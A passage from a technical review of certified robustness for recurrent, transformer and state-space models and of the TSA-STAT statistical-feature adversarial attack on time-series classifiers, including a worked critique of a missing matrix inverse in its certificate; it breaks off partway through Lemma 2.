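The true limit lies between the two figures, and the gap between them widens as the sequence gets longer. Limits per slice are not quite comparable, since more slices give the attacker more places to make changes. However, the largest certified total change also falls, from 0.46 with four slices to 0.22 with fourteen. Certifying 1,000 images on 16 graphics processors took about four hours with four slices and a day with fourteen.

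*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster way to find bounding planes. Its verifier, PROVER, samples 100 points on the surface and fits a plane to them by linear programming. The plane may cut through the surface between samples, so PROVER calculates exactly how far it crosses and shifts it by that amount. PROVER also fits extra planes using samples from different parts of the region. Any weighted average of valid planes is also valid, so it can adjust the weights by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. For changes to the first of seven slices, PROVER took 348 seconds per image and POPQORN 2,160.

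PROVER's results also depended mainly on sequence length. When every pixel could change by up to 0.01, it certified 91% of correctly classified images cut into four slices and 63% of those cut into seven. Using four times as many hidden units had no comparable effect, and PROVER certified 95% at four slices.

Ryou and colleagues also verified the processing that turns a sound recording into the network's input. On spoken digits, with changes of up to one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak, the basic version of PROVER certified 70% of recordings. When they used plain intervals, which give looser bounds, for two of the processing steps, squaring and taking logarithms, the figure dropped to 20%.

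*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes, regions described by a centre plus a sum of shared error terms. After two readings, the watch's smoothed rate would be 73.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Every number that depends on the first reading contains the same e₁, so errors can cancel, which separate intervals do not allow. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) credits this with tighter bounds.

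### Splitting the hard cases

When the bounds are too loose to prove robustness, a verifier can split the problem into cases. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits the range of one neuron at a time. In its example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the bounds don't prove that the correct class wins. One neuron's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09. Splitting that range at zero removes the need to approximate ReLU, which is linear on each side. The correct class then scores at least 0.23 against the rival's at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 against at most 0.17 in the other, which proves that it wins over the whole range.

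Each split can double the number of cases, so the method splits only a few neurons, chosen by their estimated influence on the score. For ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, splitting proved 25 of 50 cases where the old method had failed on sequences of 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. For LSTMs with 32 units, it proved 23 of 34 such cases at two steps and 8 of 50 at seven. These counts may overstate the gain because they refer to the first radius at which the old method failed. The radii increased in steps of 0.001, so each new proof may enlarge the certified radius only slightly.

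In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that remains true from one step to the next. This avoids following the network step by step. In the watch example, if h starts between 60 and 80 and every reading lies in that range, h stays in it however many readings arrive. Finding a useful invariant is harder for an LSTM, and Ryou and colleagues point out that the method applies only to simpler recurrent networks.

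### Attention

A transformer compares every pair of positions in a sequence by multiplying a vector from one position (a query) by a vector from the other (a key). The product determines how much the second position contributes to the output at the first. Both factors are uncertain, as in an LSTM, and every output also depends on the whole sequence.

The first verifier for transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They bound each product with a formula instead of a search. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then

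xy ≥ bx + ay − ab,

because (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative. The error is exactly (x − a)(y − b), so doubling both ranges makes the largest error four times as big.

On restaurant and shop reviews, with one word vector altered, the average certified l2 radius was 0.48 for a transformer with one layer, 0.15 with two and 0.07 with three. These radii were 48%, 14% and 7% of the distance (about 1) at which replacing a word with another from the vocabulary could change the answer. With three layers, plain intervals certified a radius of less than a billionth. The averages came from ten sentences of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shi and colleagues removed a step that divides by a standard deviation, because this made the bounds tighter, and did not attempt large pretrained models.

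The 2022 survey reports that later zonotope methods achieved radii up to 28 times larger on longer sentences. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) computes the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of a bound on it. But *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

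### Star sets for sensor data

The star sets that Pal and colleagues use for batteries and engines are more flexible than zonotopes. A star is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, where the coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. A linear layer maps one star exactly to another by changing the centre and directions while keeping the inequalities unchanged. The same is true of a convolution, which applies the same weights all along the series, so the method accepts series of different lengths. The networks in the study were convolutional and had no hidden state to feed errors back.

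One study checked 100 windows of battery data, each with five channels and 30 time steps, and allowed the charge estimate to be off by 5%. With noise of 1% of the mean in every channel at every step, it proved that all 100 estimates stayed within the tolerance. With 2.5% noise, it could prove this for none of them. This doesn't show that the estimates would fail, since on average 74% of the computed range still lay within the tolerance. The average time per window rose from 36 to 59 seconds as the noise increased. For jet engine data with 17 channels, the study left out noise in every channel at every step because it took too long to compute.

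### Recurrences that intervals can follow

The watch's formula can also be written as new h = 0.5h + 0.5x. In this version h appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range at every step. An LSTM's formula can't be rearranged this way, because its gates depend on the hidden state that they multiply.

In Mamba and some other newer sequence models, each state is by design the old state multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, plus a new term, and both the number and the term depend only on the layer's input. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove that passing intervals from one step to the next then adds no looseness, although the intervals may be loose within a step. They trained small models on film reviews. For Mamba and two similar designs, intervals overstated the model's sensitivity by a factor of between about 500 and 180,000,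 but this factor hardly changed as the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 words. For LSTMs and the related GRUs, the largest certified change to a single word shrank by a factor of more than 8,000 within 16 steps, and the intervals certified nothing at a distance of 128 steps.

Zonotopes with more error terms reached further back in the gated networks but required more computation. Training can also help. One small model related to Mamba classified 84% of reviews correctly. It had certificates for 72% of them that held however many times a passage was repeated before the review, even if an attacker replaced words with synonyms. However, the model's memory was limited to about 512 words, so most of the repeated text had faded from it before the review began.

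### Size, length and the comparison with smoothing

| Work | Network | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | LSTM, 32 units | 14 slices of an image |
| Ryou and colleagues | LSTM, 4 layers of 256 units | up to 6 seconds of motion data in half-second windows |
| Shi and colleagues | Transformer, 3 layers | 32 tokens, one altered |
| Pal and colleagues | Convolutional network | 30 steps, 5 channels |
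| Lin and Hong | Simple recurrent network, 128 units | 45 steps |
| Lin and Hong | LSTM, 32 units | 7 steps |
| Xie and Alanwar | Mamba and similar, 2 layers of width 64 | repeated text of any length |

All of these networks are small, and the proofs for gated networks with every step altered cover at most a few dozen steps. A single heartbeat recording can easily have more. Smoothing is not limited by network size or sequence length. For example, PROVER's bound of 0.01 per pixel corresponds to an l2 distance of at most 0.28 over an image of 784 pixels. With σ = 0.4, a smoothed classifier of any size would cover all of those changes if the leading class were certain to have 76% of the votes, though not every network can reach that share under so much noise.

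In return, a direct proof has no error probability, and the user can run the original network once per input without voting or abstaining. However, Xie and Alanwar caution that their proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. They repeated most of their calculations with bounds that include rounding errors, but even these bounds do not cover a network deployed at lower precision.

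Statistical methods can also be applied to the original network. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples the hidden states that a control system can reach and estimates, with a stated confidence, how often the system misbehaves. This scales to cases where exact methods become intractable, but a low failure rate does not rule out a rare failure state that an attacker could seek out.

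## Why compare time series by their statistical features?

Smoothing and direct verification both need a threat set, and most proofs so far define it by limiting either the l2 distance or the largest change to any single reading. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that neither limit suits time series, because an altered series can stay within either limit and still truly belong to another class. They instead limit the change in statistical features, such as each channel's mean and standard deviation.

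### Close series with different labels

The evidence comes from benchmark datasets such as Chlorine Concentration, which contains single-channel series of 166 steps in three classes. Some series from different classes are no more than 0.3 apart in l2 distance, a typical difference of about 0.023 per step. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that takes one step in a direction chosen to increase the model's error, changed series by about 0.3 on average when its limit was 0.3. The overlap between attack sizes and distances between classes may be larger than this suggests, because the usual version of the method moves every reading by the full limit. Over 166 steps, that would be an l2 distance of 0.3 × √166 = 3.9.

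The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer. In several signals from HAPT, a dataset of human activities and posture changes with six channels and 200 steps, the attack changed at least one reading by 1.5 or more. But many pairs of HAPT series from different classes differ by less than that at every step. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, a related slide presentation, gives similar figures for WISDM, a set of phone accelerometer recordings of six activities. The smallest l2 distance between two WISDM classes ranges from 0.003 to 0.015 on a normalised scale, depending on the pair.

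Close pairs of series from different classes also limit certified radii. If a classifier labels both series correctly, no altered series can lie within the certified radius of both, so the two radii add up to at most the distance between the series. For a pair 0.3 apart, at least one radius is 0.15 or less, whatever the model or the method of proof.

However, these distances are only between the closest pairs, and a few borderline or mislabelled recordings could account for some of them. One could also set the limit below the smallest distance between classes. The argument against l2 is stronger when harmless changes are also large, because no single limit can then include them and exclude the harmful ones. For example, raising every reading of the watch by ten beats, or starting it a minute late, moved the series outside its certified radius without changing the trend.

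Some researchers have kept distance limits and added restrictions that suit time series. Zhang and colleagues consider a single distance limit insufficient for forecasting, so they limit both the number of time steps an attacker can change and the size of each change. By default, the attacker can change only the most recent steps, which the researchers found more vulnerable. They also multiply the size limit by the variance of the input to suit series of different scales. Because variance is in squared units, doubling every reading makes this limit four times as large. Fink and colleagues give each channel its own limit, since some channels vary more than others. They also regard an adversarial example as spurious if the attack cannot continue when the next reading arrives.

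In forecasting, an attack that changes overlapping windows separately could give the same reading several different values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires the change at each time stamp to be the same in every window that contains it.

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) defends the l2 limit by comparing two attacks whose changes have the same l2 length. The sign method moves every reading by the same amount, up or down, which can visibly shift whole stretches of a series. A step along the gradient changes most readings very little and concentrates on the parts that most affect the classifier's output. The paper proves that the gradient step contains less low-frequency movement, which is the easier kind to see, and argues that it also increases the model's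 error more. But if two changes of equal l2 length can differ this much in visibility, l2 length alone does not determine whether someone would notice a change.

### The definition and its features

In TSA-STAT, an altered series X′ is an adversarial example of X if

‖Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)‖∞ ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and F(X′) ≠ F(X).

Sᵢ(X) lists the value of feature i for each of the n channels. The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any channel, so no channel's mean can change by more than the limit for means, and the same holds for the other features. Each feature needs its own limit because the features have different units and ranges.

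For one channel with readings x₁ to x_T, the features in the experiments are:

- mean: μ = (1/T) Σ xₜ
- standard deviation: σ = √((1/T) Σ (xₜ − μ)²)
- skewness: (1/T) Σ (xₜ − μ)³ / σ³
- kurtosis: (1/T) Σ (xₜ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3
- root mean square: RMS = √((1/T) Σ xₜ²)

Skewness is positive when the readings have a longer tail above the mean than below it. Kurtosis is high when a few readings lie very far from the mean. For the watch's series (70, 72, 76, 78), the mean is 74, the standard deviation 3.16, the skewness 0, the kurtosis −1.64 and the RMS 74.07. Belkhouja and Doppa omit the square root from their RMS formula, but they assume it in the next line.

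The RMS adds very little to the other features. Expanding the square in the formula for σ gives RMS² = μ² + σ², so two series with the same mean and standard deviation always have the same RMS. If the mean changes by at most ε₁ and the standard deviation by at most ε₂, the RMS changes by at most √(ε₁² + ε₂²). A separate limit on the change in RMS therefore excludes more series only if it is smaller than this bound.

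Statistical features can distinguish between changes that are the same size in l2 distance. Suppose a sensor alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 for 100 steps, except for one spike, where the reading is 1.1 instead of 0.1. One change lowers the spike to 0.1, and another raises every reading by 0.1.

| | Original | Spike removed | All readings raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
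| Maximum difference | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation | 0.148 | 0.1 | 0.148 |
| Skewness | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Kurtosis | 26.7 | −2 | 26.7 |
| RMS | 0.148 | 0.1 | 0.184 |

If the spike is an abnormal heartbeat, removing it changes the correct label, while the constant shift could be harmless sensor drift. A tight limit on kurtosis and looser limits on the mean and RMS would allow the drift but not the removal of the spike. The maximum difference also distinguishes these two changes, but it would be the same for a drift of 1 as for removing the spike.

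### Choosing the features

Belkhouja and Doppa justify their approach by citing earlier research that classified time series accurately from statistical features alone. They began with nine candidates: the five features above, the median, the mode, the interquartile range and autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself. They then tested on part of the WISDM data whether an optimiser could bring each feature of an altered series close to its original value. After dropping features that did not converge properly, they repeated the test with combinations of up to four. They report similar patterns on the other datasets.

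Each final set contains the mean, standard deviation and RMS, plus either skewness or kurtosis. Belkhouja and Doppa stopped at four features because more would have slowed the attack for negligible benefit. Since the RMS can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation, each set has only three independent features.

This test selects features that are easy to control during an attack, but it does not measure whether series with similar features belong to the same class. Autocorrelation, the only candidate that depends on the order of the readings, is in neither final set, so neither set reflects their order. Belkhouja and Doppa also do not report the smallest feature distance between classes to compare with their l2 figures. That distance matters because the same objection would apply if series from different classes had nearly equal features.

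Knowledge of the sensor can give a better reason to choose a feature. Belkhouja's doctoral dissertation, *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (2024), describes StatOpt, a later version of the framework for wearable activity monitors. It generates training data that imitate natural disturbances, such as a device worn at a different angle. According to the slides, StatOpt preserves skewness, kurtosis and body acceleration, which combines the acceleration along all three axes.

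Suppose an accelerometer reads (3, 4, 0) and someone turns it by 90° about its third axis, so that it reads (4, −3, 0). The l2 change is √50 ≈ 7.1, which is larger than the norm of the reading itself, but the total acceleration is 5 both times. Total acceleration stays constant during the same activity because turning the device changes the direction of the measured vector but not its length. The mean and standard deviation of a single axis lack this physical justification, since turning the device can change both.

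### The attack

TSA-STAT creates altered series with a polynomial:

X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X² + … + a_d X^d.

The powers and products apply to each reading separately, and each aₖ is a table with one coefficient for every channel and time step. With degree d = 1, for example, the attack multiplies each reading by one coefficient and adds another.

Gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, looks for the lowest value of

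L = max(largest rival score − target score, −20) + Σᵢ ‖Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)‖∞.

The first term, the classification loss, compares the network's score for the wrong class the attacker is targeting with its highest score for any other class. This term stops falling once the target class leads by 20. After that, the total loss can fall only through the second term, the feature loss, which adds up the changes in the features.

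The limits εᵢ do not appear in this formula. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common l2 attack, moves the altered input back inside its limit after every step. Belkhouja and Doppa point out that a similar correction is not straightforward for statistical features, so their attack only penalises feature changes. The search stops when L falls below 0.1 or after 5,000 steps, in which case it returns the best coefficients found. If the target class leads by 20, L is below 0.1 whenever the feature changes add up to less than 20.1, so the stopping rule does not enforce small changes. Belkhouja and Doppa conclude from convergence plots that the attack satisfies the limits empirically, but they give no values for the εᵢ.

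The sum also counts changes in all features equally, even though the features have different units. Converting an accelerometer's readings from units of gravity to metres per second squared makes changes in the mean, standard deviation and RMS 9.8 times as large but doesn't affect changes in skewness and kurtosis. The attack would then give more weight to preserving the first three features.

An attacker could easily enforce part of the definition exactly by shifting and rescaling each channel of X′ to restore its original mean and standard deviation, and therefore its RMS. This wouldn't change the skewness or kurtosis of X′, but the attacker would then have to check that the model still gives the wrong answer.

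The same procedure can produce a universal attack, which uses one set of coefficients for many series. Belkhouja and Doppa fit the coefficients to a collection of series, with a separate set for each class the model originally predicts. The attacker can then apply them to a new series without optimising again.

### Do polynomials reach more series?

Theorem 1 of TSA-STAT states that, within the feature limits, polynomials of degree 1 or more can produce strictly more altered series than an additive change X + δ. This is false for a single series X. Any altered series X′ equals X + δ when δ = X′ − X, so additive changes can produce every series that a polynomial can. A polynomial with a₁ = 1 and a₀ = δ can likewise produce every series that an additive change can, so the two sets are identical.

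The proof by Belkhouja and Doppa compares the polynomial with a constant δ that cannot depend on X. With that condition the theorem makes sense as a statement about one rule for many inputs. Consider the rule x′ = 148 − x, a polynomial of degree 1, for two heart-rate series:

| Original | After the rule | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 72, 76, 78 | 78, 76, 72, 70 | 8, 4, −4, −8 |
| 72, 72, 76, 76 | 76, 76, 72, 72 | 4, 4, −4, −4 |

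The rule preserves the mean and standard deviation of both series. No single δ can produce the same results, because the two series need different changes. Adding the first row's change to the second series would give (80, 76, 72, 68) and raise its standard deviation from 2 to 4.5. The rule also reverses the real trend, so the new series would not be valid adversarial examples, but the calculation shows that one polynomial can change each series differently, which one additive change cannot do.

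The slides similarly justify the polynomials on the grounds that they generalise to a universal perturbation. The experiments fit this explanation, since polynomials of degree 1 or more fooled the networks more often than a constant additive change did in universal attacks on WISDM. Degree 3 brought no significant gain, so Belkhouja and Doppa used degrees 1 and 2. StatOpt's overview diagram shows an additive transform instead of a polynomial.

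Polynomials can still affect an attack on a single series by changing how gradient descent searches. Suppose that increasing one altered reading x′ increases the loss at rate g, and that the step size is η. With an additive change, one step moves x′ by −ηg. With a polynomial, each coefficient aₖ changes by −ηg·xᵏ, so x′ moves by

−ηg(1 + x² + x⁴ + … + x^(2d)).

With degree 2, a reading of 2 moves 21 times as far as a reading of 0 for the same g, so the attack concentrates its changes on readings far from zero, such as peaks. This could produce an adversarial example sooner or make the search less stable, but it does not enlarge the set of series that the attack could reach.

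### How well the attack works

Belkhouja and Doppa tested the attack on nine datasets and three convolutional networks. They computed the altered series using one network, without querying the other two, and then tried them on those two. They also tested the attack on versions of the networks that had undergone adversarial training, which adds attacked series with their original labels to the training data. Attack effectiveness is the share of altered series that receive the wrong label chosen by the attacker.

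On HAPT and WISDM, effectiveness was 0.7 or higher in most cases, including many where the network had been adversarially trained with other attacks. Effectiveness was lower on Chlorine Concentration and Synthetic Control, and on Chlorine Concentration it was about the same as that of the fast gradient sign method.

Belkhouja and Doppa also applied the altered series to two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, again without queries.

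| Dataset | Classes | Channels × steps | Success on LSTM | Success on GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 3 | 1 × 166 | 39% | 49% |
| Synthetic Control | 6 | 1 × 30 | 80% | 71% |
| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel | 3 | 1 × 128 | 89% | 87% |
| CricketX | 12 | 1 × 300 | 58% | 56% |
| CricketY | 12 | 1 × 300 | 58% | 53% |
| CricketZ | 12 | 1 × 300 | 57% | 55% |
| HAPT | 12 | 6 × 200 | 37% | 43% |
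| WISDM | 6 | 3 × 200 | 50% | 41% |
| Character Trajectories | 20 | 3 × 182 | 5.7% | 5.5% |

The attack transferred well to recurrent networks on some datasets but hardly at all on Character Trajectories, where the Carlini–Wagner attack also transferred poorly. The success rate rose to about 80% on most datasets when any wrong label counted as a success.

A high success rate does not show that the altered series kept their true labels. Belkhouja and Doppa address this with t-SNE, which maps similar series close together. In their maps of HAPT and WISDM, TSA-STAT's altered series lie about as close to the originals as PGD's, or closer. But standard t-SNE measures similarity by Euclidean distance, which they consider unsuitable for time series. They did not run the more direct test of asking people who know the data to label the altered series.

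They also argue that if l2 and maximum-difference attacks suited time series, training a network on them would protect it against TSA-STAT. This doesn't follow, because such training prepares a network for changes within a chosen distance, and a limit on statistical features allows series much further away. For example, raising every reading by 0.1 changes the mean by only 0.1 however long the series is, but the l2 distance grows with its length. TSA-STAT's success therefore shows that training against one threat set may not protect against another, but not which set contains the more realistic changes.

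### Training on the altered series

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary data if altering some series changes their true class, because the network then learns from wrong labels. Belkhouja describes an earlier experiment in which training with the fast gradient sign method and PGD cut accuracy on WISDM from 93% to 78%. He attributes the loss partly to series that lie close together but have different labels.

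In the TSA-STAT experiments, Belkhouja and Doppa found that training with the sign method, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack generally reduced accuracy on unaltered test series, and that the sign method reduced it most. Training with TSA-STAT did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it, for example from 90% to 97% for one network on Synthetic Control and from 83% to 96% for another on Chlorine Concentration.

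These gains are the best evidence in the study that the feature penalty often preserves true labels, since training on many mislabelled series would probably have made the networks less accurate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs too, even when the changes are too small to alter what a picture shows. TSA-STAT's polynomials may also have worked as data augmentation, giving the networks more varied examples of each class.

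## How is the statistical-feature certificate computed?

Li and colleagues used Rényi divergence to prove an l2 radius for a smoothed classifier. Belkhouja and Doppa adapt that proof to obtain a limit δ on the change in each channel's mean. Their Algorithm 2 computes δ from the classifier's predictions under noise, using the formula in Theorem 2. Lemma 2 extends the result to features other than the mean. However, Theorem 2 uses the noise's covariance matrix where it should use the inverse, which can make δ more than a hundred times too large.

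### Algorithm 2

The user chooses a shift for each channel, a covariance matrix C and a number of draws. The list of shifts is called μ. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the noise in each channel, and the other entries describe how the noise in one channel varies with the noise in another. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw noise from two Gaussian distributions that both have covariance C. One has mean 0 and the other has mean μ.
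2. Add each draw to X, run the classifier F on the result and record the label.
3. Compute the share of each label under each distribution.
4. If the two distributions have different top labels, decline to certify X.
5. If all the copies with shifted noise got the same label, return that label with δ = ‖μ‖∞, the largest shift in any channel.
6. Otherwise, return the top label with the δ given by Theorem 2.

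Suppose X is a WISDM recording with three channels and 200 steps, μ is 0.01 in every channel, and the noise has variance 0.1 and is independent between channels. Out of 1,000 draws, F labels 925 of the shifted copies "walking" and 75 "jogging", and "walking" is also the most common label among the unshifted copies. The formula gives δ = 2.1. Belkhouja and Doppa interpret this as a guarantee that F gives the same label to every series whose channel means are each within 2.1 of X's.

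The unshifted copies matter only in step 4, since the formula uses the label shares of the shifted copies. The algorithm never runs F on X without noise, so the result can at best apply to the label F outputs most often under noise, as in other smoothing certificates.

If the top labels differ in step 4, the shift μ has changed the vote, so a δ of ‖μ‖∞ or larger cannot be right. A smaller δ might still be valid, so declining to certify is safe but may miss a valid guarantee. If the labels agree, the algorithm has tested only one shift, and the guarantee for all other shifts depends on the formula.

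### Theorem 2 as printed

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest label shares among the shifted copies, and let s be the sum of all the entries of C. Theorem 2 states that the two distributions have the same top label if

‖μ‖∞² ≤ max over α ≠ 1 of (2/(α·s)) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2(½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)))).

Algorithm 2 sets δ² equal to the right-hand side, which we can write as V/s, where V depends only on the votes. V is larger when the vote is more one-sided. For shares of 0.925 and 0.075, V = 1.35. In the example, C has three diagonal entries of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere, so s = 0.3 and δ = √(1.35/0.3) ≈ 2.1.

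The proof computes the Rényi divergence between the two noise distributions and replaces the separate shifts with the largest one. It then compares the result with Li and colleagues' value for the divergence needed to change the top label. In their l2 certificate, the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere and the radius is σ√V.

The earlier method treats an n × T table as one long list of numbers, so it works for any number of channels, not only for one as Belkhouja and Doppa say. The matrix C adds the option of using a different amount of noise in each channel and noise that is correlated between channels.

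### The missing inverse

For two Gaussian distributions with means μ and 0 and the same covariance C, Belkhouja and Doppa give the divergence as (α/2)μ′Cμ, where μ′ is μ written as a row. They credit the general formula to a 2013 paper by Gil, Alajaji and Linder. The correct expression is

D_α = (α/2)μ′C⁻¹μ.

We can check this by completing the square. The density of a Gaussian with mean μ is proportional to exp(−½(z − μ)′C⁻¹(z − μ)). The divergence requires one density to the power α times the other to the power 1 − α, so the exponent contains

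α(z − μ)′C⁻¹(z − μ) + (1 − α)z′C⁻¹z = (z − αμ)′C⁻¹(z − αμ) − α(α − 1)μ′C⁻¹μ.

The first term on the right belongs to another Gaussian, centred on αμ, which integrates to 1. The second term leaves a factor of exp(½α(α − 1)μ′C⁻¹μ). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the correct expression, ½αμ′C⁻¹μ. If the noise is independent and every variance is σ², this becomes the formula behind the l2 certificate, αL²/(2σ²), where L is the length of μ.

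The inverse matters because a shift is hard to detect when it is small compared with the noise. For the same votes, doubling the standard deviation of the noise should double δ, but the printed formula halves it.

A simple classifier shows how wrong the result can be. Suppose a sensor has one channel and F outputs "high" if the mean reading is above 0 and "low" otherwise. The series X has mean 0.19, and μ is 0.01. Each draw of noise moves the whole channel by a random amount with variance 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1. The means of the shifted copies are centred on 0.2, two standard deviations above the boundary, so 97.7% of these copies are "high". Most unshifted copies are also "high", so the algorithm continues. These shares give V = 2.66, so the printed formula returns δ = √(2.66/0.01) = 16.3. Yet lowering every reading by 0.2 changes both F's output and the vote. With the inverse,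 the formula gives √(2.66 × 0.01) = 0.16, which is a valid limit.

The error also appears when the units change. Converting an accelerometer's readings from units of gravity (g) to metres per second squared multiplies them by 9.8 and their variances by 96. The limit on the mean should therefore also be multiplied by 9.8, but the printed δ is divided by 9.8 instead. A limit of 1 g becomes 0.10 m/s², or about 0.01 g, even though the recordings and the classifier's outputs are the same.

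The sum of the entries of C appears in the proof, the theorem and the algorithm, so the mistake is more than a misprint. It appears in both the preprint and the journal article by Belkhouja and Doppa. They repeated Theorem 2 unchanged in a 2023 extended abstract, and Belkhouja repeated the theorem, its proof and the algorithm in his 2024 dissertation. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of workshop slides, still presents the certificate and the lemma that extends it to other features.

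### Noise over time

With the inverse restored, the theorem still does not specify how the noise varies over time. It describes μ as a list of n numbers, one per channel, but adds the noise to a table of n × T readings. The noise could be drawn once per channel and shift all of that channel's readings by the same amount, or it could be drawn again at every time step.

Drawing the noise once per channel gives a divergence of (α/2)μ′C⁻¹μ. Redrawing it at each of the T steps multiplies this by T, because the divergences of the steps add up. The classifier can then average out the noise over time, which makes a constant shift much easier to detect.

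For three uncorrelated channels with variance 0.1, C⁻¹ is diagonal with entries of 10. If every channel shifts by d, then μ′C⁻¹μ = 30d². With one draw per channel, the correct limit on d is √(V/30), but the printed limit is √(V/0.3), or 10 times as large. With 200 independent steps, the correct limit is √(V/6,000), and the printed limit is about 141 times as large.

The table shows what this means for 1,000 draws, treating vote shares as exact probabilities and giving all the remaining votes to one rival.

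| Shifted copies with the top label | δ as printed | δ with the inverse, one draw per channel | δ with the inverse, new draws at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0070 |
| 925 | 2.12 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| 999 | 4.70 | 0.47 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is the l2 certificate of Li and colleagues in another form. For 925 votes, their radius would be √0.1 × √1.35 = 0.37. Spreading a change with that l2 norm evenly over 600 readings moves each reading by 0.37/√600 = 0.015.

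### Smaller steps in the proof

To get from μ′Cμ to a limit on the largest shift, Belkhouja and Doppa replace every entry of μ with ‖μ‖∞. This gives an upper bound only if no entry of C is negative. Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.9. The entries of C add up to 0.2, so this replacement gives an upper bound of 0.2 on μ′Cμ when no shift is larger than 1. But if one channel moves up by 1 and the other down by 1, μ′Cμ is 3.8. With a covariance of −1, the entries would add up to 0, and δ as printed would be infinite.

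Simply replacing C with its inverse would not solve this problem. If the covariance is +0.9, C has only positive entries, but C⁻¹ has diagonal entries of 5.26 and other entries of −4.74. These add up to 1.05, while opposite shifts of 1 give μ′C⁻¹μ = 20. A valid bound adds up the absolute values of the entries of C⁻¹ instead. If a is that sum, the corrected limit is

δ = √(V/a) with one draw per channel, or √(V/(aT)) with new draws at every step.

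C must also be invertible. Belkhouja and Doppa require only that C be positive semi-definite, which allows noise that never moves the channels in some direction. The votes then contain no information about shifts in that direction.

Two other errors in the proof are harmless. The general Gaussian formula swaps the weights of the two covariance matrices, which has no effect here because the matrices are the same. Belkhouja and Doppa also reverse the two distributions in the Rényi divergence when they state Li and colleagues' lemma about changing the top label, and the order affects the divergence. For shares of 0.925 and 0.075 and α = 2, the lemma requires a divergence of at least 1.28. In the printed order, the divergence from an even split is only 0.54, so the lemma is false as they state it. The proof works once the lemma is corrected, because two Gaussians with the same covariance have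 the same divergence in either order.

A more serious problem is that the label shares p₁ and p₂ come from the shifted copies, so the proof covers shifts around X + μ rather than X. The top label stays the same if every channel's shift is within δ of μ. Around X, the proof therefore covers shifts only up to δ − ‖μ‖∞. With one draw per channel and 925 votes, this lowers the limit from 0.21 to 0.20.

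The loss can also be total, leaving a protected region that does not contain X. This happens with the values from one experiment in which Belkhouja and Doppa set μ to 0.1 and used 5,000 draws. With those values, and with variance 0.1 and new noise at every step, a vote of 4,999 to 1 gives a corrected δ of only 0.038 for a WISDM recording. Using the shares from the unshifted copies, which the algorithm has already collected, would avoid the problem and make the shifted copies unnecessary.

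### Vote shares as probabilities

Algorithm 2 treats the observed vote shares as exact probabilities. It leaves out the confidence bound that randomised smoothing normally includes, so the certificate has no stated error probability. For 925 votes in 1,000, the 99.9% lower bound on the probability is about 0.895. Using this bound instead of 0.925 reduces the corrected limit in the example from 0.21 to 0.18 with one draw per channel.

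Sampling error matters most when all the votes agree. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, the formula gives an infinite δ, so Algorithm 2 returns ‖μ‖∞ instead. But the user chose μ before seeing any votes, so ‖μ‖∞ doesn't measure how robust the classifier is. In the example with μ = 0.01, an input with 999 matching votes out of 1,000 gets a printed δ of 4.70, while one with all 1,000 matching gets 0.01, even though its votes are more consistent.

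Belkhouja and Doppa reason that a classifier that answers correctly under all the sampled perturbations must be robust to any perturbation of that kind, but a finite sample cannot prove this. For 1,000 matching votes, the bound of 0.993 gives V = 4.1. The corrected δ for the three channels is then 0.37 with one draw per channel, or 0.026 with new draws at every step. A returned value of 0.01 is below both limits. With μ = 0.1 and 5,000 matching votes, the limits are 0.45 and 0.032, so the returned value of 0.1 would be too large for noise that changes at every step.

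### Lemma 2

Lemma 2 states that once there is a certified bound for the mean, bounds for other features "can be derived consequently". The proof considers one channel and gives the following maximum values, where σ is now the standard deviation of the series:

- root mean square: δ² + σ²
- skewness: G(δ)/σ³, where G(μ) = (1/T) Σ (xₜ − μ)³
- kurtosis: |K(δ)|/σ⁴ − 3, where K(μ) = (1/T) Σ (xₜ − μ)⁴

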